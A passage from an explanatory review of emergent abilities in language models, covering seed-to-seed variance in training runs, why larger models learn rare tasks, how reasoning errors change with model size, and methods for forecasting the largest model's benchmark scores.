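If each unit has a 1 percent chance of starting with values that work, and one such unit is enough, a network with 10 units succeeds about 10 percent of the time, one with 100 units 63 percent, and one with 300 units 95 percent. The chance rises gradually even though each run either succeeds or fails. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* proposes a similar explanation for attention heads, and reports that adding heads consistently lowered the loss on two artificial tasks. A network that is too small to carry out the method will fail whatever its starting values, so luck can't explain the minimum capacity.

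### Clusters and the choice of metric

Exact-match scoring could split a single broad cluster of training runs into two. If answers are 40 digits long and errors are independent, a run that gets 90 percent of digits right would score 1.5 percent, while one that gets 99.9 percent right would score 96 percent.

Zhao and colleagues tested this possibility with a continuous measure. For each test problem, they took the highest loss on any token of the correct answer, then averaged these values over all problems. They chose the highest loss because mistakes are rare, so an average over the whole answer would hide them. This measure is still demanding, but it has no cut-off at which a small improvement earns full credit. The addition runs still formed two clusters. The pattern was weaker for counting, where the failing runs were more spread out.

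This result complicates both sides of the dispute over metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that apparent jumps come from scoring and that progress is smooth under continuous measures. In these experiments, the average over many runs did improve fairly smoothly, but two models of the same size could differ greatly whether or not the measure was continuous. A jump between two models in the same family can therefore reflect a real difference in what they learned.

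A difference in ability between two model sizes need not be an inevitable result of size. Between the minimum capacity for a task and the size at which nearly every run succeeds, the ability is neither absent nor present in the sense of the 2022 definition. It would be more accurate to report the share of runs that learn the task at a given size with a given recipe, such as 30 percent.

### From artificial tasks to language

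Counting and addition may exaggerate the role of chance. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoids comparing network designs on problems longer than those in training, because the results are often unstable and depend on the random seed and the order of the data. Zhao and colleagues therefore also looked for clusters in two language tasks.

One task was to turn English statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct rule moves the main verb's "does" to the front. A simpler but wrong rule moves the first auxiliary verb, here "doesn't". The practice questions fitted both rules, but other sentences in the training text mostly favoured the correct one. The test sentences fitted only the correct rule. The researchers trained 80 models at each size, each from a different random seed.

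Scores for models with 3 layers clustered around 70 percent. Most models with 6 layers scored 100 percent, but some scored zero. The larger models each applied one rule consistently, but the random seed influenced which rule they learned. A researcher who trained only one model at each size could therefore have seen the score rise to 100 percent or fall to zero as size increased.

The other task used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Training these from scratch many times would have cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues reset the last attention layer and the output layer, which turns the network's internal activity into token probabilities, to random values. They then continued training the whole model on a mixture of news text and MMLU exam questions, and repeated this with 80 different sets of random values.

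When MMLU questions made up 5 percent of the mixture, most of the 0.5B models scored close to zero. With 10 percent, they split into one cluster near zero and another at 25 percent or above. With more than 20 percent, all 80 scored around or above 25 percent. The 1.5B models consistently scored that high with only 10 percent.

The experiment is weak evidence about reasoning because the two clusters differ mainly in whether the model had relearned the multiple-choice format. A score near zero, far below guessing, means a model wasn't answering in the required format. "Success" for the 1.5B models means they answered in that format and did about as well as guessing or better, but they still scored below the original model.

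Comparing the two sizes also doesn't isolate the effect of parameter count, because the 1.5B models went through the training data five times and the 0.5B models only twice. With fewer MMLU questions in the mixture, the 1.5B models split into clusters too, so the size at which success becomes reliable depends on the amount of relevant data.

The clusters also appeared in the 0.5B models' loss on MMLU, where a statistical test for more than one peak gave p < 0.001, so they are not just a product of marking answers right or wrong. Loss on the training text had only one peak across the 80 runs. These results show that models developed for practical use can fall into clusters when they relearn a skill from barely enough data.

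The experiment doesn't show what 80 full training runs would produce. All the re-initialised models of one size inherited most of their parameters from the same original run, which might make them more alike than independently trained models. The short period of further training might leave more of them stuck in the failing cluster than full training would. The experiment also tested only two sizes, so it can't show how the chance of success changes between them.

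### Families with several full runs

PolyPythias, an extension of EleutherAI's Pythia family, is the broadest public test of complete language-model training runs across both seeds and sizes. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) describes ten runs at each of five sizes: 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. The seeds change both the model's starting parameter values and how the training text is divided into batches.

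The researchers' main finding was that runs of the same size usually scored about the same, with larger models doing better on the easier benchmarks. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, which the researchers defined as scoring more than two standard deviations from the mean for that size. Both were models with 410 million parameters, the largest size in the family, and their training loss had spiked. If either had been the only run at that size, the largest model would have looked weaker than it normally is.

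Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between training runs with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On two sets of science questions, kappa settled at about 0.5, so models with nearly the same score often disagreed on individual questions. A benchmark average can therefore be stable even if chance affects which skills each model acquires.

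*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* found this kind of variation in the same 50 runs. In one test, the model read a string, then the same string without its last token, and had to supply the missing token. Some seeds at the smaller sizes never learned to do this, while all ten seeds succeeded at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million. Larger models also learned earlier on average. During training, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped from one checkpoint to the next, so the jump doesn't depend on scoring answers as right or wrong.

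But the main analysis used only one prompt per task, and the paper reports that when a model learns a task varies between prompts. In the appendix, a comparison limited to models that copied correctly on every prompt includes only seven of the ten models with 410 million parameters. So the size at which all ten seeds succeed depends partly on which prompt the researchers chose.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of five PolyPythias seeds at each size. Late in training, predictions from different seeds became more alike in the larger models, but in the smallest models they ended about as far apart as they had started. Predictions of rare words differed most. This suggests that a single small model is a less reliable guide to others of its size than a single large model is,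 although an average over many tokens can't show whether the runs fall into distinct groups.

This evidence doesn't settle the question for reasoning. On the harder benchmarks, PolyPythias models of every size did no better than guessing, so there was no threshold to compare across training runs.

Larger models have been retrained less often, and most of those that have been retrained lack the skills in dispute. In the *DataDecide* suite, only the 1-billion-parameter models have three complete runs per recipe. At smaller sizes, the second and third runs stop after a quarter of the planned computation. On most tasks, the standard deviation between complete 1B runs is up to 2 percentage points for some recipes. Allen-Zhu reports swings of 2 to 4 points for models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. All of those models failed a simple two-step test, which required inferring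 one person's birth year from a statement that this person was born in the same year as someone else.

When only one run exists, the variation between its last few checkpoints gives a rough estimate of the noise between runs. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained ten 1B models with different starting values and ten with different data orders. If a benchmark's scores varied more between these runs, they also tended to vary more between the final checkpoints of a single run, with R² values of 0.82 and 0.86. This method works for ordinary noise, but it could miss a second cluster of scores. A run that has failed to learn a task may score close to zero at every late checkpoint, even if other seeds would succeed.

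In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on the same 210 billion tokens in the same order, with different starting values. Their final scores were close together, averaging 4.1 percent on the GSM8K word problems (standard deviation 0.5 points) and 70.1 percent on HellaSwag (standard deviation 0.1 points). If half the runs had scored 20 points higher than the rest, the standard deviation would have been about 10 points, so large clusters in the overall scores are very unlikely.

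On MMLU, though, all ten models scored close to chance. Madaan and colleagues then trained a 13-billion-parameter model for longer, and its MMLU score jumped at about 800 billion tokens, on both accuracy and a continuous measure. The ten smaller runs had stopped at about a quarter of that many tokens. The jump comes from a single run, so it is unknown whether runs with other seeds would jump at the same point.

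## What does a larger model learn that its smaller sibling does not?

Retraining a model many times shows how often each size learns a task, but not why a larger model learns tasks that a smaller sibling misses, or whether more training data would let the smaller one catch up. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) studied both questions in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They first used a simple network whose best solution they could calculate exactly, then inserted invented tasks into the training text of five OLMo language models. In both settings, the small models mainly missed tasks that were rare in the training data.

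### Loss that more data can't remove

A common formula for the loss of a model with N parameters, trained on D tokens, is

L(N, D) = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

L₀ is the loss that no model can avoid, and researchers fit A, B, α and β to training runs. The second term shrinks only when the model grows, and the third only when the training data grows.

Suppose the second term is 0.20 for a small model and 0.10 for a large one, and the large model has enough data to bring its third term down to 0.08. The large model's loss is then L₀ + 0.18. Unlimited data would remove the small model's third term, but its loss would still be L₀ + 0.20. If the large model's second term were 0.15 instead, its loss would be L₀ + 0.23, and the small model could match it by training on more text. A large model may therefore reach a loss that a much smaller sibling never could, but its only advantage over a sibling close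 to it in size may be that it learns faster.

Huang and colleagues offer this argument as motivation, not proof. The formula summarises finite training runs, and they note that the power law might not hold as data grows without limit. The formula also can't be used to determine what the remaining 0.02 consists of. The small model could be slightly worse at everything without lacking any particular ability.

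### Which features a small network keeps

To find out what a small model misses, Huang and colleagues trained simple networks on a mixture of up to 32 tasks. Each task requires the network to work out certain weighted sums, called features, of a list of random input numbers. A feature's strength is the share of the task's error that learning it removes, up to a constant. A network of width N must compress its input into N numbers and calculate the answers to every task from those alone. Features of different tasks don't overlap, so the network has room for only N of them.

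They proved that the network with the lowest possible loss keeps the N features with the highest utility, where

utility = frequency of the task × strength of the feature

If the network leaves out a feature, it makes an error equal to the feature's strength whenever the task comes up. The total loss is therefore the sum of the omitted features' utilities.

Suppose one task makes up 95 percent of the training data and another makes up 5 percent. In both, the j-th feature has a strength of 1/j², so the first five strengths are 1, 0.25, 0.11, 0.0625 and 0.04. A feature's utility is its strength multiplied by its task's share of the data. The common task's first five features therefore have utilities of 0.95, 0.238, 0.106, 0.059 and 0.038. The rare task's first feature has a utility of 0.05, so it ranks fifth among the features of both tasks.

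| Width | Feature added | Total loss | Common task's error remaining (percent) | Rare task's error remaining (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common, first | 0.695 | 39 | 100 |
| 2 | Common, second | 0.457 | 24 | 100 |
| 3 | Common, third | 0.352 | 17 | 100 |
| 4 | Common, fourth | 0.293 | 13 | 100 |
| 5 | Rare, first | 0.243 | 13 | 39 |
| 6 | Common, fifth | 0.205 | 11 | 39 |

A network of width 4 never retains any of the rare task, however long it trains. Increasing the width to 5 cuts the error on that task by 61 percent. The same increase lowers the total loss by only 0.05, which is between the drops from the width increases just before and after it (0.059 and 0.038). The rare task therefore has a size threshold, even though the total loss declines smoothly.

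The network learns the rest of the rare task only at larger widths. The task's second feature ranks tenth, so the error stays at 39 percent until width 10 and then falls to 24 percent. If the task had only one feature, the network would go from learning none of it to solving it completely in a single step.

The threshold also depends on the data mixture. The rare task's first feature enters at width 3 if the task makes up 12 percent of the data, at width 10 if it makes up 1 percent, and at width 32 if it makes up 0.1 percent. Weaker features, like rarer ones, enter at larger widths. If the rare task's first feature had half the strength, it would enter at width 7 instead of 5.

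Trained networks behaved much as the theorem predicts. In the simplest test, with 32 tasks of one feature each, the networks learned the tenth most common task at a width of about 10, the twentieth at about 20, and so on. When Huang and colleagues made some tasks more complex by spreading their strength over more features, frequency alone no longer predicted which tasks a network would learn, but utility still did. When they extended training from 100,000 steps to a million at six widths, the error on tasks that a network had no room for stayed about the same as if it had always guessed the average.

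Every network in these experiments could learn any one of the tasks when trained on it alone. The threshold comes from competition between tasks for limited capacity, unlike the threshold in the counting and addition experiments, which was a minimum capacity below which no run succeeded with any seed. A small model that fails to learn a task in pre-training might therefore still learn it from later training focused on that task.

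### How common tasks overwrite a rare one

The theorem describes the best solution, but not how training reaches it. Each training step changes the parameters in the direction that most reduces the loss on the current batch of examples. If a task is rare, nearly all of these steps adjust the parameters to suit other tasks.

How much training on the common tasks changes a network's parameters depends on how much of those tasks it has yet to learn. Huang and colleagues showed that this effect is at most a constant times the square root of the remaining error on the common tasks, so cutting that error to a quarter halves the limit. A wide network has room for nearly all the important features of the common tasks. Once it has learned them, further training on those tasks hardly changes its parameters, and what it has learned about the rare task survives. In a narrow network, there is always more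 error to reduce on the common tasks, so training on them keeps overwriting what the network has learned about the rare task.

The simplest case is a single neuron that two tasks compete for. Suppose a rare example has tilted the neuron slightly towards the rare task. Each step on the common task then multiplies that tilt by about 1 − 2η, where η is the size of a training step. With η = 0.01, about 36 percent of the tilt is left after 50 common steps and less than 2 percent after 200. If a rare example arrives only once every 200 steps, the neuron loses almost all of the tilt from one example before the next arrives.

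To test this in larger networks, Huang and colleagues withheld the rare task for between 64 and 1,280 steps, then supplied all the missed examples in one batch. Narrow networks learned some of the task from each batch and lost it before the next, while wide networks kept enough to build on. Longer gaps harmed learning at every width, but far more in narrow networks. The total number of rare examples was the same for every gap, so the difference must come from what the networks forgot between batches.

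### Invented tasks in real training text

In the language-model experiment, Huang and colleagues trained five OLMo models on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, in about 50,000 batches. The models are called 4M, 20M, 300M, 1B and 4B, though their full parameter counts are somewhat higher, from 7 million to 4.7 billion.

The researchers invented two tasks that the models were very unlikely to encounter anywhere else. They assigned a hidden number from 0 to 99 to each of 100 random vocabulary tokens. In the comparison task, two of these tokens are followed by one of two label tokens, which shows whether the first number is smaller than the second, as in "address analyze pony", where "pony" is the label for true. In the modular addition task, the third token is the one whose number equals the sum of the first two numbers, with 100 subtracted if the sum reaches 100.

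Each task has 10,000 possible pairs. The researchers trained the models on half of the pairs and tested them on the rest, so memorising the training examples was not enough to pass. They varied how often the examples appeared, from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches.

Only the larger models learned the rare versions of the tasks. In modular addition, only larger models that had seen the task often enough moved from memorising examples to applying the rule to new pairs. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills that small ones* reports that the successful combinations of model size and task frequency were almost exclusively larger models at higher frequencies. Even the larger models failed when examples were too scarce.

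The effect of model size on a task depends on how often its examples appear in training, and the comparison task shows this most clearly. With 10 to 100 examples per batch, models of every size followed roughly the same curve of task loss against loss on ordinary text. This agrees with the shared curves that Du and colleagues found. The larger models were ahead only because they learned everything faster.

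With one example per batch, each training pair came up only about ten times on average in the whole run. The smaller models followed the same curve as the larger ones at first, then left it one after another, levelling off at different values on the task while their loss on ordinary text kept falling. For a rare enough task, a larger model can therefore do better than a smaller one that predicts ordinary text equally well.

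The researchers also repeated the test of forgetting. They inserted one comparison example in every batch, or 10 every 10 batches, and so on up to 100 every 100 batches, so the total number of comparison examples stayed the same. Small gaps between insertions made almost no difference, but larger gaps led to a higher loss on the task.

A direct test for interference focused on the neurons most involved in the comparison task. It measured how closely the changes ordinary text made to those neurons lined up with the direction that would improve the task. This measure, cosine similarity, is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20M model, where ordinary text kept pushing the neurons back and forth along the direction the task needed. In the 1B model it was almost exactly zero (± 0.02), so ordinary text left the task nearly undisturbed.

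Some of that difference arises simply because random directions overlap less in a wider network. The measurement also doesn't prove that interference stopped the 20M model from learning. A stronger test would remove the interfering part of each update from a small model and check whether it then learned the rare task. Research on training one network for several tasks has already produced methods for removing such conflicts.

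### What the OLMo experiment shows about sharpness

This is the best-controlled evidence that a larger sibling can learn something a smaller one doesn't. The models shared their training text and general design, the researchers controlled how often each task appeared, and the test pairs were new to every model. A difference in distillation, a contaminated test or a badly chosen context window can't explain the result.

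The training may still have favoured some sizes. All five models started with the same learning rate, although developers usually give small models a higher one, as EleutherAI did with Pythia. Better-tuned small models might have learned somewhat rarer tasks. The smallest model also had half as many layers as the others.

The model sizes are too far apart to reveal a sharp threshold. Each model is 3.4 to 13 times the size of the next smaller one, with the widest gap between 20M and 300M. The smaller models' loss on the comparison task levels off at different values, which suggests a graded effect, at least on that measure.

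The size at which a model learns a task depends on how often the task appears in its training data. By changing only that frequency, Huang and colleagues could get a smaller model to learn the task with more examples, or a larger one to fail with fewer. They suggest that increasing a task's frequency may take fewer resources than building a larger model.

Commercial models are harder to compare because their developers seldom publish how often a skill occurs in the training data. Two siblings trained on slightly different mixtures could have different thresholds for the same skill. Even with identical data, different skills could have thresholds at different model sizes.

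The theory may not extend unchanged to reasoning in today's largest models. Huang and colleagues did not test models above 4B, or small models trained for far longer than usual. In the language models, they varied only frequency, because the complexity of a natural task is hard to define. They present competition between tasks as one of several possible explanations, along with limits on what a small network can represent and the faster learning of large networks.

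### The same errors at three sizes

A larger model might solve more problems because it has learned a different way of reasoning, or because it reasons in much the same way but makes fewer mistakes. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the written reasoning of Qwen3 models with 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters on three kinds of puzzle. In ZebraLogic, the model works out who lives in which house from a list of clues. In the 24 Game, it combines four numbers to make 24. In PlanBench, it finds a sequence of moves, such as picking up and stacking blocks, that reaches a goal.

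| Puzzle | 1.7B (percent correct) | 8B (percent correct) | 32B (percent correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic | 49.0 | 70.2 | 75.4 |
| 24 Game | 80.8 | 78.0 | 78.8 |
| PlanBench | 2.6 | 25.6 | 57.1 |

On PlanBench, the smallest model scores close to zero and the largest scores above half, a pattern people usually call emergence. Scores on the 24 Game show no such trend. Part of the rise on ZebraLogic comes from the 8,192-token limit, which cut off 40 percent of the smallest model's answers and 23 percent of the largest model's. On PlanBench, the limit cut off fewer than 3 percent of answers at any model size.

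Li and colleagues used a language model to label each reasoning step by its function, such as deriving a result, making an assumption or checking a claim. An ordinary program then combined the labelled steps into a tree of everything the model being studied had established so far. Because these puzzles have answers that a program can check, it could also determine whether each step was valid and whether a solution was still reachable from that point.

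They used this tree to define eleven types of error. For example, a model may abandon an assumption that would have led to the answer, or keep working from one it has already rejected. They counted the errors per 100 steps on about 85 problems per puzzle, using the same problems for every model.

All eleven types occurred at all three model sizes. The table gives the changes in frequency that were too large to be due to chance, calculated from the rates of change that Li and colleagues report.

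| Error | From 1.7B to 8B | From 8B to 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a workable assumption for a false reason | −52 percent | No clear change |
| Working from an assumption already rejected | −50 percent | −22 percent |
| Deriving a result that the facts don't allow | −36 percent | No clear change |
| Deriving the same result again | −19 percent | No clear change |
| Rechecking a result when nothing has changed | −18 percent | No clear change |
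| Dropping a subgoal that was still achievable | +57 percent | No clear change |

The other five types didn't clearly change at either step. On this evidence, the larger models have the same faults as the smaller ones, but show some of them less often.

One bad step ruins a plan, so the p^k formula could explain much of PlanBench's rise from 2.6 to 25.6 percent. It fits the next rise less well, because the score more than doubled from 8 to 32 billion parameters while invalid derivations, the error behind most of the 8B model's wrong answers, became no less common overall. The error rates combine all three puzzles, so they could hide an improvement in planning. The 32B model may also be better at correcting its errors before it answers.

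Size may still have an effect even where there is no clear change. The error most strongly linked to wrong answers was committing to an answer that contradicts the model's own results or the puzzle. Its estimated rate fell by about a third from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, but the margin of error included no change. Testing more problems might reveal a real decline.

The method could also miss a new kind of reasoning. Li and colleagues developed their eleven broad labels on the reasoning of the 8B model. If the 32B model used a strategy that no smaller model did, the labels might record it only as ordinary valid steps. The study therefore shows that the known types of error persist as models grow, but it does not rule out that larger models learn new ways to reason.

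### Where the larger model pulls ahead

*Where Larger Models Excel* (Lin and Huang, 2026) looked for strengths instead of errors. It compared Qwen3-32B with Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-120B with GPT-OSS-20B, running each model ten times on every question. On average, the larger Qwen3 model led by 6.43 percentage points and the larger GPT-OSS model by 7.38. The gap varied greatly between subjects.

| Subject | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B |
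|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (percent) | 64.3 | 68.4 | 62.1 | 71.2 |
| Physics (percent) | 55.6 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 64.7 |
| Chemistry (percent) | 62.2 | 73.2 | 50.6 | 68.0 |
| Programming (percent) | 55.3 | 58.6 | 62.4 | 63.7 |

Both larger models had their biggest lead in chemistry, 11 points for Qwen3 and 17 for GPT-OSS. Chemistry questions depend on many specific facts and exceptions. If some of these are rare in training text, the leads would fit the theory that small models miss rare material. But nobody has measured how often the relevant facts appear in either family's training data.

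To study the reasoning behind the gaps, Lin and Huang kept only questions on which the larger model's success rate exceeded the smaller model's by at least 60 percentage points. This left 115 questions for Qwen3 and 106 for GPT-OSS, about 4 percent of the total. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a correct solution by the larger model and an incorrect one by the smaller model, and asked it to describe what the larger model did better. They then grouped nearly 4,000 of these descriptions by meaning.

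The advantage that recurred most across subjects was "constraint-guided reasoning." The larger model works out conditions that any answer must satisfy, then uses them to rule out possibilities and check its steps. The smaller model more often tries possibilities one by one. In chemistry, for example, the larger Qwen3 model would use a quantity that must stay constant to rule out an answer that a rule of thumb suggested.

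The smaller models usually first went wrong by failing to put the problem into a suitable mathematical or logical form, or by making an error while carrying out the steps. They seldom misread the question. Several of the larger models' advantages in programming were more mundane, such as keeping track of a variable after each operation or copying a string without losing a character. In these cases, the larger model seems to do more reliably what the smaller one can already do.

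The choice of questions and the instructions to Gemini limit what can be concluded from this. Gemini was told which solution was correct and asked to explain why it succeeded, so it would probably have found an advantage in any such pair. Using constraints well may simply be something correct solutions have in common. To separate size from correctness, Lin and Huang could have given Gemini a right and a wrong solution by the same model, or pairs in which only the smaller model was right. If constraint-guided reasoning distinguished those pairs equally well, it would be a sign of a correct solution at any model size.

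They also argue that the smaller models fail because they fundamentally lack the ability, since repeated attempts at a question tended to fail at the same stage. But they divided errors into only five stages, two of which cover most of the work in solving a problem, so repeated attempts could easily fail at the same stage for different reasons. They also deliberately selected questions that the smaller model usually gets wrong.

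Given the error counts in Li and colleagues' study as well, the two Qwen3 models most likely differ in degree. The 8B model can reject an assumption that violates a constraint, and the 32B model still sometimes ignores a constraint. The larger model seems to set problems up well more often, and on a small set of questions that is enough for the 8B model to fail almost every time while the 32B model usually succeeds.

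### A change in the model's internal activity

A model's written reasoning may not reflect everything it computes, so a change in method might be visible only inside the network. In *The Geometry of Thought*, Anderson (2026) compared the internal activity of two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on problems in law, science, mathematics and programming. At each token, a network's final layer holds a list of several thousand numbers. Anderson counted the independent dimensions needed to capture 95 percent of the variation in these lists across problems.

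The count for legal problems fell from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger. It fell by a fifth in programming, barely changed in science (from 237 to 235), and stayed at 501 in mathematics. Anderson compares the drop for legal problems to a liquid forming a crystal and calls it a phase transition, in which the larger model organises legal reasoning in a new and simpler way.

The measurement captures reasoning less directly than this suggests. Anderson took the count from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so it describes how the model represents the problem. The figure of 501 is also suspicious because it occurs in three cases (law in the 8B model and mathematics in both models). An upper limit in the calculation could explain the repetition. If there is such a limit, the true fall in law could be larger than reported, and a change in mathematics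 could have gone unnoticed.

A second measure doesn't have this problem. It compares the direction in which the model's internal state moves, between the end of the prompt and the end of the answer, across problems. A score of 1 means the direction is the same every time. For law, the score rose from 0.72 in the smaller model to 0.94 in the larger one, while for mathematics it was about 0.95 in both. This is evidence that the two models really do differ in law, but size may not be the cause. The smaller model is from the Llama 3 release and the larger one is from Llama 3.1, so their training differed too.

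Anderson acknowledges that two model sizes are too few to distinguish a sharp transition from smooth compression, and proposes testing models of about 14 and 33 billion parameters. Llama 3 has no models between 8 and 70 billion parameters, so that test would need another model family.

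## Can the largest model's score be predicted from its smaller siblings?

The 2022 definition implies that nobody could have predicted an emergent ability from smaller models. Researchers can test this claim by hiding the largest model's score, forecasting it from the smaller models' scores, and comparing the forecast with the actual score.

As a quick test, the table gives two forecasts of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model's score. One comes from an S-curve fitted to the scores of all seven smaller models, and the other from an S-curve fitted to only the two largest of those seven.

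| Task | Forecast from seven siblings (percent) | Forecast from two siblings (percent) | Real score (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring words with shifted letters | 54 | 57 | 38 |
| Two-digit addition | 74 | 100 | 100 |
| Three-digit addition | 16 | 99.9 | 80 |

On three-digit addition, the forecasts are more than 80 points apart, and the small models' scores don't show which to trust. On the word puzzle, the forecasts agree but are too high. A straight line against the logarithm of size would have forecast 38 percent, which is almost exactly right, even though the S-curve fits the seven smaller models more closely. With so few smaller models, the forecast depends mostly on which curve is chosen.

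### Borrowing data from other families

Most open families have only three to five sizes. To get more data, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, NeurIPS 2024) pools about 100 public models from many families. Compute alone can't put these models on one scale because some families use it more efficiently than others, so the paper builds a shared scale from benchmark scores.

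Across 77 base models from 21 families, models that do well on one standard benchmark tend to do well on others. The scores come from eight benchmarks, including tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. Because the scores rise and fall together, three measures that combine them capture about 97 percent of the variation. The main measure is roughly a weighted average of all eight scores and captures nearly 80 percent by itself.

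Within each family, the main measure rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute, with an R² above 0.9. The slopes differ widely. Ten times the compute adds 0.52 to the measure in the Llama-2 family but only 0.17 in Pythia. For a family with three sizes, such as Llama-2, a high R² is weak evidence of a linear trend, because three rising points often lie close to a line.

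Finally, they fit an S-curve to the target task:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)))

Here S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's values on the three measures, and the β weights and α come from the fit. A fuller version allows for a minimum score above zero, but this was unnecessary for most tasks.

Ruan and colleagues tested the method by hiding the 30 models trained with more compute than Llama-2 7B and forecasting their scores from the other 47. For two arithmetic tasks, they lowered the cut-off to a quarter of that compute because too many of the 47 could already solve them. All four tasks in the table come from the 2022 list of emergent abilities. Errors are root-mean-square values for the hidden models, on a scale of 0 to 100. The last column, calculated from the fitted curves, shows how much more compute a Llama-2 model would need to go from 10 to 90 percent.

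| Task | Error using the three measures (points) | Error using compute alone (points) | Compute increase from 10 to 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 6 | 11 | 157-fold |
| Persian question answering | 6 | 14 | 78-fold |
| Three-digit subtraction | 11 | 25 | 6-fold |
| Two-digit multiplication | 10 | 35 | 95-fold |

Ruan and colleagues also published their curves in May 2024. That September, they checked the curves against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and found that the curves predicted their performance well.

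The extra models also filled the gaps that a single family leaves between its sizes. With dozens of models to compare, the scores on all four tasks followed a smooth curve instead of appearing to jump.

Chain-of-thought prompting, which the 2022 survey listed as an emergent technique, behaves similarly on the GSM8K word problems. In the fitted curves, its benefit grows quickly but continuously, from zero for a Llama-2 model trained with 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs to about 10 points at the compute of Llama-2 7B and 44 points at ten times that compute.

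These forecasts had two advantages that a developer planning a new model would lack. First, the method uses each hidden model's own benchmark scores to place it on the scale, so the model must already exist. A developer forecasting an untrained model would have to extrapolate its three measures from its siblings, which adds another source of error. Second, on most tasks the ability had begun to appear below the cut-off. At the cut-off, the fitted curves put a Llama-2 model at 16 percent on subtraction, 18 percent on multiplication and 9 percent on unscrambling. Only on Persian question answering, at 2 percent, was the ability barely visible at that point.

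### When every smaller model is still guessing

If all the smaller models score at chance, an S-curve fitted to their scores is flat and predicts that the largest model will also score at chance. There are two methods for finding signs of progress that these scores don't show.

Wu and Lo forecast scores on easy and hard questions separately, because the two can move in opposite directions and cancel out. Their method, Slice-and-Sandwich, sorts the questions into three groups by how well small models do on them. They fit separate polynomials to the easy and hard groups, using a continuous score based on the probability of the right option. They then average the two curves and convert the result to accuracy, using the relation between the continuous score and accuracy in small models.

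On MMLU, the method predicted the rise in scores, while an ordinary S-curve missed it. On arithmetic, the S-curve did fairly well but missed the acceleration. Wu and Lo plot these forecasts against the real scores but don't measure the error, so the forecasts' accuracy is hard to compare with that of other methods.

Part of the result also comes from the choice of polynomial. Wu and Lo fit a parabola to scores on the hard questions. Among small models, these scores fall and then level off, and a parabola that does this must rise again. The forecasts got worse when they used a fourth- or sixth-degree polynomial for the hard group or a seventh-degree one for the easy group. They also chose the cut-off for each task by looking at where accuracy took off. A real forecaster with only the small models couldn't do this, and wouldn't know whether the rise was about to start or would take a hundred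 times more compute.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, change the small models instead. They treat the score as flat until the model's loss L falls to some value E, after which it climbs in a straight line:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

When they fine-tuned models on examples of the task, weaker models began to climb, which means that E moved to a higher loss. More examples moved it further. For D examples, they fit

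E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

and then extend this curve down to the handful of worked examples in an ordinary prompt. The result is a forecast of the loss at which models will begin to do the task without fine-tuning.

They tested the method within one family, OpenLLaMA, which has models of 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They fitted the curve only to checkpoints of the 3B model, which did little or no better than chance without fine-tuning, and checked the forecast against the two larger models. On all four tasks, the forecast was within 0.1 nats of the actual starting point (a nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms).

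By leaving out the later 3B checkpoints, Snell and colleagues measured how far ahead the method works. It could forecast the start of the climb from models with 4.3 times less compute on MMLU, 3.9 times less on GSM8K, 2.3 times less on CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA. These ranges are useful but, on this evidence, too short to have covered the thirteenfold gap between the two largest GPT-3 models. Snell and colleagues contrast them with OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4, which used models with up to 1,000 times less compute, but on tasks where scores had already begun to climb.

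Snell and colleagues also made a forecast that nobody can check. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 solved only 0.16 percent of APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The researchers estimate that a Llama 2 model would begin to improve at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The predicted loss at that point is only 0.15 nats below the 70B model's, yet a model would have to be more than four times as large to reach it. At that scale, an error of 0.1 nats could make the predicted size two to three times too large or too small.

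### Why many forecasts fail

Multiple-choice tests are especially hard to forecast. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues traced each step in calculating a score across five model families. The calculation starts with the probability that the model gives the correct option out of everything it could write. The scorer then rescales the probabilities of the listed options to add up to 1 and gives the model credit if the correct option has the highest probability.

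On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the first of these quantities had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90 percent of questions. When the calculation included only the listed answer options, that share fell to 40 percent. Accuracy was even more weakly correlated with compute.

The score is hard to predict because the probabilities of the wrong options also change as models grow. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 2 percent and the most tempting wrong one 1 percent, while a larger sibling gives them 4 and 5 percent. The probability of the right option has doubled, as a forecaster might have predicted, but the model now gets the question wrong. Switching to the Brier score doesn't help, because it uses the rescaled probabilities too. A continuous metric can smooth a jump in the average without making individual questions easier to forecast,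 which limits the argument that such metrics make abilities predictable.

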